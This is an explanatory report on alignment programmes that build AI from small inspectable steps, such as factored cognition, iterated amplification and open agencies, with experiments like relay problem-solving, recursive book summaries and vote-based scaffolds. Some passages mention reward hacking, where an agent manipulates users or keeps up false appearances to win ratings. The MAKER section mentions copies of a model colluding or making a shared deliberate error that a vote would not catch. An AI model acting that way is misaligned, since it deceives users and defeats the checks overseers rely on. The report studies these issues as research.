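# Alignment programmes that relied on building AI from many small, inspectable steps

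## The shared bet on small, inspectable steps

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what people intend. Between about 2016 and 2024, several groups in the field proposed building powerful AI by combining many narrow steps that people could read and check, instead of training one large system to get good results. The proposals were called factored cognition, comprehensive AI services, process-based systems, open agencies and cognitive emulation. Their backers relied on much the same safety argument, though they disagreed about a good deal, including how capable each part could safely be.

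### Calls, scaffolds and training

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights, that takes in text and produces text. Each request to it is a *model call*, and information carries over from one call to the next only if it is included in the next call's text. Ordinary software around the model, called the *scaffold* or harness, controls which calls are made, what text each one contains and what happens to the output. A scaffold can be very short. For example, it might ask the model for search terms, run the search, then ask for a summary of each result.

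*Factored cognition* means solving a hard problem by splitting it into small subproblems that each need little context. The non-profit Ought built its research around this idea, and its guide *Factored Cognition* uses "recipe" to mean a program that describes how to break down a task. This report uses the wider term *compositional system* for a system whose ability comes from combining parts that each have a role a person can understand and check.

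Training sets the values of the weights. In *end-to-end training*, a developer scores the whole system's final result, and an algorithm adjusts all the weights at once to improve the score, regardless of how this changes what the parts mean. *Reinforcement learning* applies this to systems that act. The system attempts a task and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the choices made in high-reward attempts more likely. Supervision is *outcome-based* if the reward depends only on the task's result, such as whether the code passed its tests or the user left five stars. In *process-based* supervision, a judge assesses whether each step is sensible without looking at the task's result. A *trained agent* is a model that was trained on whole tasks, usually with reinforcement learning, and so chooses its own steps and how to use tools.

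### One question, built two ways

In Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an essay of April 2022, one example is a person who wants to know whether iron supplements will help or hurt them. Ought wrote out a procedure that such a person might follow, and added that it was far from a great one. Turned into a scaffold, it comes out roughly like this:

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
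| Clarify | The user's question | A sharper question: which kind of iron, which hoped-for benefit, what would settle the decision |
| Search | The sharper question | Search terms, which ordinary software runs against a database of papers |
| Check relevance | The sharper question and one paper | Yes or no: does the study address this question or a close one, in people similar to the user? |
| Check design | One paper | Yes or no: is it a randomised controlled trial, or a meta-analysis of such trials? |
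| Check quality | One paper and any critiques of it | Yes or no: is the risk of bias acceptable, with no glaring flaw? |
| Filter | All the yes and no answers | The papers with a yes on every check (plain software, no model call) |
| Summarise | The surviving papers | An answer that explains the evidence; if no paper survives, the scaffold relaxes the question and searches again |

If the search returns forty papers, the three checks alone take 120 model calls, and the scaffold can log every one. An inspector who doubts the final answer can open the log, find that the system dropped a certain trial because one call judged it non-randomised, and read the trial to check. If the judgement was wrong, the inspector knows which step to repair. The call that checks a trial's design also contains nothing about the user, so the model has no information about which verdict the user would prefer. However,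 the inspector still can't see how the model arrived at a yes or a no within a single call. Ought acknowledged this limit, noting that the layers inside any neural network take whatever values make the whole network work well.

In the other design, a developer gives one network the question and a set of papers, shows its answers to users, and adjusts all the weights towards answers that users rate highly. An inspector of this system can see the question, the answer, the rating and many unlabelled numbers. Testing it on thousands of questions would show how often it goes wrong, but if a trial had no influence on an answer, nothing in the system records why.

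A second difficulty with the ratings is that a user can say on the day whether an answer was satisfying, but usually can't say whether the iron will do any good. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) uses user satisfaction as its example of a measure that is easy to collect but becomes unreliable when optimised. An agent that maximises it with reinforcement learning may keep up false appearances or manipulate people into giving high ratings. This is called *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the training measure without doing what it was meant to capture.

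A developer can also keep the boxes from the table but train them all together on user ratings, in which case the labels may stop being true. A box called "check quality" would drift towards passing whichever studies lead to summaries that people like. Ought illustrated the problem with MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind that has separate networks for representing the position, predicting how it will change and choosing moves. Training tuned all the networks jointly for reward and for consistency with each other, so none of them has to correspond to anything a person would recognise, including the part that appears to be a model of the world. To judge whether anyone can inspect a system, one therefore has to know what feedback shaped each part, and not just what the parts are called.

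Many real systems fall in the middle. WebGPT, OpenAI's question-answering system that searches the web, has recognisable stages (writing a query, extracting passages and composing an answer), but it learned its search strategy from ratings of the final answers.

### Five premises

Put together from the statements of the different programmes, the safety argument goes as follows.

1. *Hard tasks can be split.* OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) has this as an explicit assumption: people who can't perform or judge a whole task can still, given a piece of it, name the clearer pieces inside. Someone who has to defend a network of servers and routers can ask separately about attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The iron question splits easily, perhaps because medicine already has checklists for this sort of thing. Ought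 itself was less sure about a problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook, where a student would have spent weeks building up the concepts. The evidence is in "Splitting a hard question into parts that can be answered separately".

2. *Each piece can be small enough to check.* OpenAI assumed that people can handle very small instances of a task, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. In a talk of May 2018 Ought described a set-up in which each person works on one subquestion for perhaps 15 minutes, and sees only that question and the answers to any subquestions they ask. No hidden state can then build up over time, because everything that moves between workers is on the record. "Keeping each model call short and narrow" takes up whether work survives being cut this fine, and "Passing information between steps in readable text" whether the record holds everything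 that matters.

3. *Checked pieces add up to a trustworthy whole.* If people have endorsed every kind of step, a bad outcome has to come about through a sequence of endorsed steps. Ought called this "far from a guarantee" and a much better starting point than the alternative. Engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope on similar grounds before it had ever unfolded in space: they understood the modules and the plan. A reader of Ought's 2022 essay objected that complexity ruins the comparison, since a program with thousands of lines of human-written code can be harder to predict than a network whose training goal is known. "Catching errors when many steps are combined" has the main evidence. "Rewarding steps instead of results" covers feedback on steps as a training method, and "Separating planning, judging and acting in open agencies" the use of some parts to check others.

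4. *The whole stays competitive with end-to-end systems.* Here the programmes contradicted each other. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, claimed that a system made of specialised AI services would sacrifice neither efficiency nor generality. Ought conceded that end-to-end training could almost always do better on any one metric, and that in computer vision and language processing the structured systems had already lost. In Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation*, a proposal from an AI company in early 2023, the writers accept outright that theirs is the slower path. See "Why trained agents overtook hand-built scaffolds".

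5. *So developers will use it.* Drexler thought the incentives to build risky self-modifying agents would be "remarkably small" once services could do the same work. Ought expected people to switch for the highest-stakes uses if early advanced systems caused trouble, provided that somebody had developed the know-how beforehand. A commenter on the essay doubted it, and asked why the people who run a system would hold on to clean roles for its parts while every commercial pressure pushed them to optimise the final metric. "Comprehensive AI services: the predictions scored" and "Cognitive emulation and its end at Conjecture" report what happened.

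Premise 5 infers adoption from competitiveness, but a system's performance doesn't fully determine whether developers use it. A law could make them use an inspectable system that performs somewhat worse, and Ought mentioned algorithmic transparency rules as a possible example. Developers might also pass over an inspectable system that performs better. Ought thought that DeepMind and OpenAI had better infrastructure for outcome-based reinforcement learning, and a research taste that favoured it even where it worked worse. A large enough gap in performance would probably still decide which system is adopted. If nobody adopts the inspectable system, it helps no one, even if the first three premises are true.

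### Who proposed what

The programmes differed most in *where* they wanted the inspectable part to be.

In iterated amplification, the scheme of Christiano and colleagues, the small steps are used to produce training data. A person answers a hard question by putting subquestions to several copies of a model and combining the replies. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly, which makes it a better assistant for the next, harder round. The finished model doesn't keep the decomposition, and may solve the task in a completely different way from the one people saw. Its users would therefore face a system as opaque as any other network, even though it was trained on the results of inspectable steps. The paper's experiments covered five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a graph, and a hand-coded program split the questions in place of a person. Christiano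 and colleagues said clearly that the experiments didn't test whether people can split interesting real tasks.

Ought's later work kept the steps in the running system. Ought built Elicit, an AI research assistant for literature reviews, and described its architecture as an implementation of factored cognition.

Drexler focused on the boundaries between services. In his view, the inside of a service can stay opaque as long as people limit its task, its resources and its channels to other services. He took this further in *The Open Agency Model*, which describes "open agencies" where some models propose plans, others criticise them and others carry out the chosen one. He stressed that the architecture describes roles, and that large models of any capability could fill all of them. That stretches premise 2 a long way, because only the assignment stays small, while the system that receives it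 may be enormous. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, the researcher who writes as davidad made a related proposal for a detailed simulation of the world in which developers could formally verify an AI system's behaviour before using it. By March 2024 he considered the draft largely out of date and pointed readers to his later programme, Safeguarded AI.

Conjecture set the strictest requirements. It wanted to reduce "Magic" inside the parts of a system as well as between them, using the word for computation that works without anyone knowing how. It also wanted to keep the whole system's abilities within a human range.

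| Programme | Who | When | The idea in a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | Christiano and colleagues | October 2018 | Train a model on answers that a person assembles from the model's own answers to easier subquestions |
| Factored cognition | Ought | May 2018 (talk) | Solve hard problems through many short, isolated pieces of work |
| Comprehensive AI services | Drexler | 2019 | Get general ability from many bounded services, with no single general agent |
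| Process-based systems | Ought | April 2022 | Give feedback on the reasoning steps and leave the results out of it |
| Open agency architecture | davidad | December 2022 | Verify an AI system inside a model of the world before it acts |
| Open agency model | Drexler | Early 2023 | Give proposing, criticising and acting to separate systems |
| Cognitive emulation | Conjecture | Early 2023 | Compose understandable parts that reason in human-like ways, within human limits |

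From late 2024 the leading developers took a different route to more capable systems. They used reinforcement learning to train models that write out a long *chain of thought*, the working a model produces before it answers or acts. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first widely known example. Developers then extended the training to whole tasks with tools such as a browser or a code editor. Models began to do for themselves much of what the scaffold does in the iron example: choosing what to search for, which papers to open and which to drop.

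## Splitting a hard question into parts that can be answered separately

In the iron example, someone who understood the whole question had already worked out the parts. In factored cognition, the workers have to find the parts themselves, and none of them spends long enough on the problem to get to know it well.

### Question trees and HCH

In the system Ought described in its 2018 talk, one person does each 15-minute piece of work in a "workspace", where they can take notes, answer the question, or ask subquestions. Each subquestion opens a workspace for someone else. Each workspace has a budget, which its user divides among the subquestions, and this limits the size of the tree of workspaces.

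Christiano and colleagues sketched how people might split the question of which of two transit systems a city should build. In a question tree it could go like this:

1. The first worker asks which design is more useful, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each.
2. The worker who gets the cost question asks separately about construction and maintenance.
3. The worker who gets the construction question asks which finished projects are comparable, and then how the new one differs from them.
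4. Two more workers answer those questions directly, and the construction worker turns their replies into an estimate.
5. The cost worker combines the estimates, which includes deciding how to weigh money spent now against money spent later, and passes one answer up.
6. The first worker compares the three replies and picks a design.

The person who lists comparable projects doesn't need to know that anyone is choosing between two designs. The design documents may run to a hundred pages, too much to paste into a question, so workers pass *pointers* to them, which are references that the next person can open a piece at a time.

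A lot depends on step 1, and 15 minutes may not be enough to find a good split. Ought's solution was to delegate this job to the tree as well. A worker can first ask how to approach the problem, then ask someone else to carry out the approach. Ought considered this in some ways the most important kind of reasoning for the scheme, because without it workers can only use the splits they think of on the spot.

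Paul Christiano's name for the idealised version is HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". The name contains itself because the arrangement does. If H is a person with a short, fixed time to answer a question, then:

- HCH₀ is H working alone.
- HCHₙ₊₁ is H with the option of putting subquestions to HCHₙ and reading the replies.

HCH itself is what this approaches as n grows without limit. If everyone asks two subquestions, a tree with n levels below the top contains 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 people, which for n = 99 is about 10³⁰. Nobody can run a tree that large. HCH is meant to define an answer that a trained model could try to approximate.

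### Iterated amplification

Iterated amplification trains a model towards that answer while only ever building one level of the tree. X stands for the current model.

1. Take a question Q.
2. *Decompose:* H writes a subquestion that would help with Q.
3. *Answer:* X answers the subquestion. H reads the reply and can ask another, up to a fixed number.
4. *Combine:* H writes an answer A to the original question.
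5. *Imitate:* train X to produce A when it receives Q alone.
6. Repeat with new questions. X is now a slightly better assistant, so H can answer slightly harder ones.

At first X answers at random and doesn't help H, so it can learn only what H can do unaided. To save human effort, the scheme also trains a second model to imitate H's choices in steps 2 and 4, and that model generates the training data for X.

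One of the five toy tasks in Christiano and colleagues' paper shows how the ability builds up. A permutation σ is a fixed way of shuffling 64 items, and the question is where item x ends up after k shuffles, written σᵏ(x). H can look up the result of a single shuffle and knows two rules:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

H can work out two or three shuffles from lookups alone, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then do four to seven shuffles by calling X twice, since σ⁷(x) is σ(σ³(σ³(x))). Once X has learned those, H can do 8 to 15, and further rounds extend this to 16 to 31 and then 32 to 63. Neither H nor anyone else ever supplies a correct answer for 63 shuffles.

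On all five tasks, X learned almost as quickly as a model trained directly on correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers, whereas amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program that did the splitting. So the loop is stable, and learning how to split a task can take far fewer examples than learning to do it. But a programmer had written a correct split for every task in advance.

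Christiano and colleagues argued that, for real tasks, a split doesn't have to be efficient. If a person working with ten copies of X does even 10% better than one copy alone, X has something to learn from.

A reader of Ought's talk was puzzled by step 5. The reader thought that if the model sees only the top question and the final answer, there is no point in breaking up a question unless it is too hard for one person to answer. In notes added to the talk later, Ought said that checking whether the trained model copies the tree faithfully might require tools for reading a network's internals.

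### Ten minutes each

Ought set out to test question-splitting with human participants. Its *Progress Update* of July 2018 announced two prototypes for building question trees, Mosaic and Patchwork. According to Ought's December update, Mosaic could by then schedule work among several users. The trials were small, and Ought's chief executive, Stuhlmüller, confirmed that the participants already knew the research behind them.

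*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes a separate experiment with more people and a simpler format. From September to November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers took turns at problems from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require some mathematical insight and a working program. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor before a new player took over. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The group started 40 problems and solved four.

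The result is less bad than it looks, because the players put in 48 hours altogether, or 72 minutes per problem, which is about what one person would have needed. Only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five players. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient than working alone. Goldhaber later said the experiment hadn't been very informative, because the choice of problems, the teams or the software could have caused the result.

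The longest chain had 41 players, and one wrong line of code survived to the last of them because nobody could both understand the program and find the fault in a ten-minute turn. One player remembered opening ten-page documents with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading. The same player did best when an earlier one had left a self-contained job. For example, one problem needed a fast test for prime numbers, which a programmer can write without knowing what it is for.

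Relay is also not much like a question tree, because its players worked in sequence on one shared problem and everyone saw all of the work. It mostly measured how much is lost when one person hands work to another. A tree would have such losses too, but in a different form.

Ought wrote in *What we do and why* (2019) that its goal for the first half of that year had been to run enough multi-user experiments to gather substantial evidence on whether factored cognition is feasible. During 2019 it switched participants from producing answers in pieces to checking an expert's answer in pieces. By October, more than 60 participants were working a combined total of over 150 hours a week.

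*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, January 2020) describes an experiment with short arguments about film reviews, each structured as a tree with a claim at the top and supporting claims below. A participant saw one step and judged whether it was valid. Participants did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones when the tree contained only the claim, but they beat chance across a range of settings when it had one or two levels of argument below the claim. However, they disagreed a lot about whether a given step was valid. *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) reports that Ought judged the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps.

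I'd expect better instructions to remove some of that disagreement.

 Even so, a real task would need trees with far more than five steps, and the errors in them accumulate.

### Language models as the workers

OpenAI tried splitting up a task whose results take people a long time to judge. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarise whole books, mostly novels. The books averaged over 100,000 words, but the model could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or fragments of words) at a time.

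Plain software cut each book into chunks. The model summarised every chunk, then summarised batches of those summaries, until one summary covered the book. At each step it also received earlier summaries from the same level as context. The people who gave feedback compared each summary only with the text the model had just summarised, so they never had to read the book. Getting feedback on whole books directly would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

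For the final test, the team took the 40 most popular books of 2020, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and over 15% got a 5. On average, the model's summaries were still significantly worse than the human ones.

Many of the faults came from the splitting itself. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's hand, meaning for a dance. The model was given only that passage and reported a marriage proposal. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir, by a version trained only to imitate human summaries, jumps from his political career to a woman called Laura who has breast cancer, without explaining why she matters. The summaries tended to read as lists of events. Wu and colleagues also worried that chapter summaries would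 leave out clues in a mystery, which look trivial until the end, and a slow build-up of love or resentment, where no single detail seems important enough to include. More training on the upper levels of the tree should have made the summaries more coherent, but the last model trained this way was noticeably worse than the one before.

Ought had also turned to language models. In *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023), a human developer decides how to split the question and improves the split by trial and error. The developer starts with the simplest split that might work, runs it on examples with known answers, reads the log of model calls to find which step failed, and then splits or rewords that step. Ought built an open-source tool called ICE for reading the logs.

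Their first task was to say whether a medical trial had used a placebo and, if so, what it was. Elicit's existing method ranked the paper's paragraphs by relevance and passed the top one to a language model. It got the yes-or-no question right for 71% of 48 trials and described the placebo correctly for 25% of 20. The developers could see from the logs that all 14 yes-or-no errors had the same cause: the ranking step had missed the passage that most clearly mentioned the placebo. They therefore knew which step to fix, which is the benefit claimed for inspectable steps in the safety argument.

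The researchers added two new routes to an answer. One copied their own reasoning by listing the groups in the trial, then asking whether any of them received a placebo. The other asked about every paragraph separately and pooled the replies. Accuracy rose to 98% on the yes-or-no question and 65% on the description. Nearly all of the improvement on the yes-or-no question came from the paragraph-by-paragraph route. The route that copied human reasoning contributed almost nothing, because whenever it found a possible placebo group, a later step flagged that participants might have been able to tell which group they were in. A simple keyword search scored 94% on the yes-or-no question, but only 10% on the description.

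Accuracy also rose on the other two tasks, from 53% to 70% on how well participants stuck to their treatment and from 38% to 69% on questions about language-processing papers. Reppert and colleagues attributed most of their gains to better use of long documents. This limits the result, since a model that reads a long paper well in one go needs less of this kind of help. The developers also had the correct answers throughout, so the study doesn't cover the case that alignment researchers care about most, where nobody can tell whether the final answer is right.

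Answering every subquestion correctly doesn't guarantee a correct answer to the full question, either. Reppert and colleagues cite 2022 work by Press and colleagues, which found that a model still got about 40% of full questions wrong when it had answered all their subquestions correctly. The model made this error less often when it wrote out its reasoning, and less often still when it asked itself follow-up questions.

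### Wentworth's objection

In August 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that this effort was going into splitting up problems, which people already know they are bad at. He called his post a rant and said it was harsher than his considered view.

Wentworth's main evidence came from ordinary working life. Large organisations constantly split problems among people and do it badly, even though most of those people are decent and trying to help. He blamed a shortage of coordination and of clean interfaces between people's work. He also pointed to tasks where two people each have half the knowledge needed. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows contract law, but an owner who also knew the law would usually get a better contract than the two of them would together. He had seen the same problem with product designers and engineers, and with customers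 and well-meaning mortgage salesmen. People have had a financial incentive to solve it for centuries, but nobody has a general solution.

A participant in the relay experiment told Wentworth that the shared notes were mostly useless, and that one player, usually the same one, would eventually ignore them and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Goldhaber and Evans also describe messy notes, but they report that on one of the solved problems the players built quickly on each other's work.

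He accepted that some problems split well, and gave production lines as an example. But he argued that an alignment method has to split nearly every problem it is applied to, including all the subproblems, and that one piece that can't be split is enough to spoil the result.

The replies mostly argued that copies of an AI model differ from employees:

- **Shared goals.** Economic theories of how economies are organised, and of where market inefficiencies come from, assume that people want different things, and copies of one model might not. Wentworth replied that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who did want the same thing, and they had no shortage of coordination problems. Another commenter backed him up with a story from a shared house during the pandemic. The housemates trusted each other completely, but they spent hours a week negotiating rules until they put a price on each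 bit of infection risk.
- **Size.** With two subquestions per worker, a hundred rounds of amplification approximate an organisation of 2¹⁰⁰ workers, which could use strategies that no human organisation can. Wentworth answered that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.
- **Reusable protocols.** People have to learn a way of working together one by one, whereas a developer who works out a good protocol for one copy has it for all of them. Wentworth accepted this one. He added that it ought to be much more central to the proposals, and that someone should test it on people as a high priority.

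The commenter who raised the points about size and protocols had also predicted the relay result. Before anyone played, he guessed that ten-minute turns would make one hard puzzle take more than 50 times as long. He thought 30-minute turns would have gone significantly better.

Another commenter agreed with Wentworth, based on his experience with engineering teams. Ten people can design a better product than one, he wrote, but only because they constantly explain things to each other until they largely share an understanding of the task. Sometimes the best fix for a problem with a laser is a different algorithm, and a person who has only seen the laser question won't think of it. This seems a more serious problem for HCH than office politics, because even identical copies with perfect motives would face it. The point about protocols is the best counterargument. Developers have since trained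 models to delegate to copies of themselves, though those models choose how to divide the task and can keep far more context than a 15-minute worker.

### What splits and what doesn't

The tests differ in who worked out the split and in how much a worker had to know to do one piece.

| Test | Who worked out the split | What one piece required |
|---|---|---|
| Toy tasks (Christiano and colleagues) | A programmer, in advance | One or two exact facts |
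| Relay (Goldhaber and Evans) | The players, during their turns | Often the whole problem and all the code so far |
| Film-review arguments (Ought) | Whoever wrote the argument | One step and its support |
| Book summaries (Wu and colleagues) | A fixed rule for cutting up text | One passage, and sometimes the rest of the book |
| Questions about papers (Reppert and colleagues) | A developer who had the correct answers | One or a few paragraphs |

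A task seems to split well if a worker can recognise what matters in one piece without seeing the others, and can report back a short answer. Examples include searching a long document for a stated fact, estimating a cost from its components, and checking many items against the same criteria. The iron question consists mostly of such tasks.

Debugging is hard to split into parts because the fault could be anywhere. Design work is hard to split when a choice in one part changes the best choice in another. The same is true of tasks where a detail only becomes important later, as in a mystery novel, and tasks that depend on concepts a person needs weeks to learn. Someone working alone on a hard problem also breaks it into parts, but they remember what they learned from the earlier ones.

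The relay was the only case in which workers had to figure out how to split the problem as they went, which HCH requires them to do on problems too hard for any of them. The relay went badly, but nobody separated out the reasons. The evidence therefore supports splitting as a way to organise tasks that someone already understands. Iterated amplification was meant for problems beyond human ability. For those problems, the first premise of the safety argument is still a conjecture, and Wentworth's examples count against it.

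### Ought and Elicit

Ought didn't follow up the film-review study with a larger study of the same kind. The only comment under Evans's post about the study is from a reader asking what had happened and what that implied for alignment schemes based on factored cognition. By the end of 2020 Ought was working on forecasting and looking for people to test a research assistant built on GPT-3. The assistant became Elicit. By January 2023 it could answer about 20 preset questions about any paper, as well as questions users wrote.

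In that month's paper on iterated decomposition, Reppert and colleagues wrote that process supervision was ahead for the moment because language models were too weak to do complex tasks in one call. They expected outcome-based training to "eventually crush" process supervision on performance without better infrastructure. Elicit left Ought later in 2023 and became a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated public purpose alongside profit.

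## Catching errors when many steps are combined

Without an answer key like the one Ought's developers had for the placebo question, a scaffold has to catch mistakes as it works. How well it can do that depends a lot on the kind of mistake.

### The arithmetic of long chains

If each step is right with probability p, and errors are independent, then all s steps in a chain are right with probability pˢ. For p = 0.99 and s = 1,000, that is about 0.004%, or one run in 23,000. The error rate per step would have to fall to about one in 10,000 for a 1,000-step chain to be free of errors nine times out of ten.

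The formula assumes that any single error makes the final answer wrong. In the iron example, if each of the 120 checks is 99% accurate, all of them will be right in only 30% of runs, but wrongly dropping one trial out of forty may well leave the answer unchanged. The formula fits tasks where each step starts from the previous step's result.

A scaffold can lower the error rate by asking for the same step several times. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, treated each reply as a vote and stopped when one answer led by k votes. Suppose that only two answers are possible, one right and one wrong. The chance that the vote goes wrong follows from a short argument:

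1. Take any sequence of votes that ends in a win for the right answer. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k right ones, so its probability is pʷ⁺ᵏ(1−p)ʷ.
2. Swap every vote. The wrong answer now wins, and the probability of this sequence is pʷ(1−p)ʷ⁺ᵏ.
3. The first sequence is (p/(1−p))ᵏ times as likely as the second, whatever w is. Every winning sequence has such a partner, so this ratio gives the odds that the vote picks the right answer.

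Probability that a step fails = 1 / (1 + (p/(1−p))ᵏ)

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, the odds are 99³ to one, or about 970,000 to one. The table shows the effect on whole chains.

| Lead required (k) | Average calls per step | Chance that 1,000 steps are all right | Chance that 1,000,000 steps are all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 2 | 2.04 | 90.3% | practically zero |
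| 3 | 3.06 | 99.9% | 36% |
| 4 | 4.08 | 99.999% | 99% |

Each extra vote of lead cuts the failure rate 99-fold, so a chain can be about a hundred times longer with roughly one more call per step. Meyerson and colleagues state more generally that the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

The expected cost also rises exponentially with the number of steps per call, m, because a call's vote is right only if all m steps are right. By the paper's formula, a million-step task with a per-step success rate of p = 0.99 would cost more than ten thousand times as much with 1,000 steps per call as with one. This is probably the best quantitative argument for small steps in the literature on compositional systems, since small steps make it cheap to compare several attempts.

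Voting rests on some strong assumptions, though. The votes on a step have to be independent, so that a second call doesn't repeat the first one's mistake. A program has to be able to tell whether two replies give the same answer, which is easy for a move in a game and hard for a paragraph of analysis. The task also has to be divided correctly, because voting makes the steps of a plan more reliable but doesn't fix a bad plan. And p has to be above one half at *every* step. At p = 0.4, raising k from 3 to 10 lowers the right answer's chance of winning from 23% to under 2%.

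### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested the method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves. When reasoning models from the first half of 2025 had to write out every move, they solved the puzzle reliably up to five or six disks, but their success rate collapsed with more. The new experiment used 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves.

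The scaffold, which they called MAKER, handled one move at a time:

1. It gave a model the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for the next move and the position after it.
2. It discarded replies that ran over 750 tokens or broke the required format.
3. It kept asking until one reply led by three votes.
4. It passed the winning position to the next step, along with the move, and nothing else.

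MAKER used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without long reasoning. About one in a thousand of the model's short replies was wrong. MAKER got every move right, using more than three million calls to the model.

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues estimated how much each model would cost for a 95% chance of success. Among the proprietary models, gpt-4.1-mini had by far the lowest projected cost, although gpt-4.1-nano was cheaper per token and o3-mini made the fewest errors per step. They estimated that this choice saved thousands of dollars. Even an expensive model that never made a mistake would have been a poor choice, because they would still have had to pay for a million moves.

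They also checked the assumption that errors were independent. In two separate runs over 10,000 sampled steps, no step went wrong both times. In the full run, independent errors should have made the first two votes both wrong on at most one or two steps. The actual number was much higher when the scaffold tried to repair and keep badly formatted replies, and fell when it discarded them. Replies beyond about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time. In one of them, the model misapplied a rule and then kept looping until it ran out of space.

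Step 10,241 needed 18 votes. The scaffold listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in the wrong replies that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model treated disk 14, at the bottom of a peg, as the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. Two of these replies chose the same illegal move but wrote the resulting position differently, so the scaffold counted them as separate candidates. The vote would have been closer if the scaffold had compared only the moves. When the team drew more votes afterwards, the right answer's lead kept growing, but the model clearly tended to repeat the mistake.

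The puzzle is an unusually favourable case. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move left it alone, and otherwise to make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. Every step therefore has the same form and one right answer, and the position fits in three short lists. A few lines of ordinary code would solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues accept this, and say they wanted to separate carrying out a plan from coming up with one. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), an announcement from the company whose lab ran the experiment, likewise describes the result as flawless execution of a known plan and leaves planning for later work.

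A preliminary experiment went a little further by having the system choose how to split large multiplication problems into smaller ones. It used votes to select both the splits and the answers. With enough votes, it solved every five-digit problem and about 95% of the six-digit ones. People worked out how to split multiplication long ago, so this is still some way from the problems iterated amplification was meant to solve.

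Meyerson and colleagues also make a safety claim similar to the one behind the alignment programmes. They argue that a model call with a narrow task and little context is easier to audit and confine, that small models can do most of the work, and that separate calls have less chance to collude. The claim about confinement seems sound. The claim about auditing is harder to believe, since nobody is going to read three million replies. The vote checks only whether copies of a model agree, so it would pass a mistake that all of them make, including a deliberate one.

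### When a few steps are much harder than the rest

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried the same approach on a puzzle called Checkers Jumping. A row of n red pieces faces a row of n blue ones across one empty cell, and the two sides must swap places by sliding and jumping forward. The solution takes (n+1)² − 1 moves. As in the Hanoi experiment, the prompt contained a complete strategy and each call made one move.

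With OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, the method failed on Checkers Jumping beyond n = 11, a chain of only 143 moves. Voting helped at first, then stopped helping. In the Towers of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate had stayed at or below 8% on every step up to 12 disks. In Checkers Jumping, most steps had almost no errors, but from n = 12 o4-mini got a few of them wrong more than half the time. Its average error rate over the chain was still low, but the whole run fails if the wrong answer is the most popular at even one step.

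When the model made an error, it had usually chosen the right move but miscounted when writing out the new position, for instance by dropping a piece from a long row of identical red ones. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the pieces might help. They also found that different models made errors on largely different steps, so a vote among different models could catch errors that a vote among copies of one model would miss.

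Pushkin and Abbé's own remedy was to add a second stage for steps where the model's first replies disagree. If the first replies all agree, the scaffold accepts the answer. Otherwise the model predicts eight moves ahead, once from the current position and once from the position before it. The scaffold discards any prediction that contradicts moves already made and uses the rest as votes on the disputed move. With this addition, o4-mini finished 56% of runs at n = 12 and 76% at n = 13, where it used almost five times as many tokens as plain voting. A unanimous wrong answer never triggers the second stage. Such answers were so common with GPT-5.2 at n = 17 that Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of first replies to 70 per step.

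These results weaken the argument for making steps as small as possible. Isolating a step keeps out clutter from earlier ones, but it also removes context that might help the model detect that its answer leads to nonsense. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long agent tasks, reaches a similar conclusion for scaffolds in general. It finds that finer splitting can create mismatches between the guidance a step receives and what it needs, so the right amount of splitting depends on the task.

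### Errors in less regular work

Outside puzzles, the pˢ formula can underestimate the chance of success, because an agent that makes a mistake may notice it. *MASIF* (2026) catalogues local errors in systems of several agents. The agent that made the error fixed it within a turn or so in 20% of cases and worked around it in another 14%. Other errors did no harm because a different agent compensated for them.

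However, fixing errors one at a time doesn't guarantee a correct result. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) tested agents on business spreadsheets and looked at the tasks in which an agent hit at least one error. On template tasks, MiniMax M2.5 fixed at least one error in 72% of these cases but delivered a fully correct spreadsheet in only 7%, usually because the rest of its work was too far off by the time it repaired the visible fault. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a stronger model with less to recover from, did much better on financial models, where it fixed an error in 50% of such cases and finished correctly in 45%.

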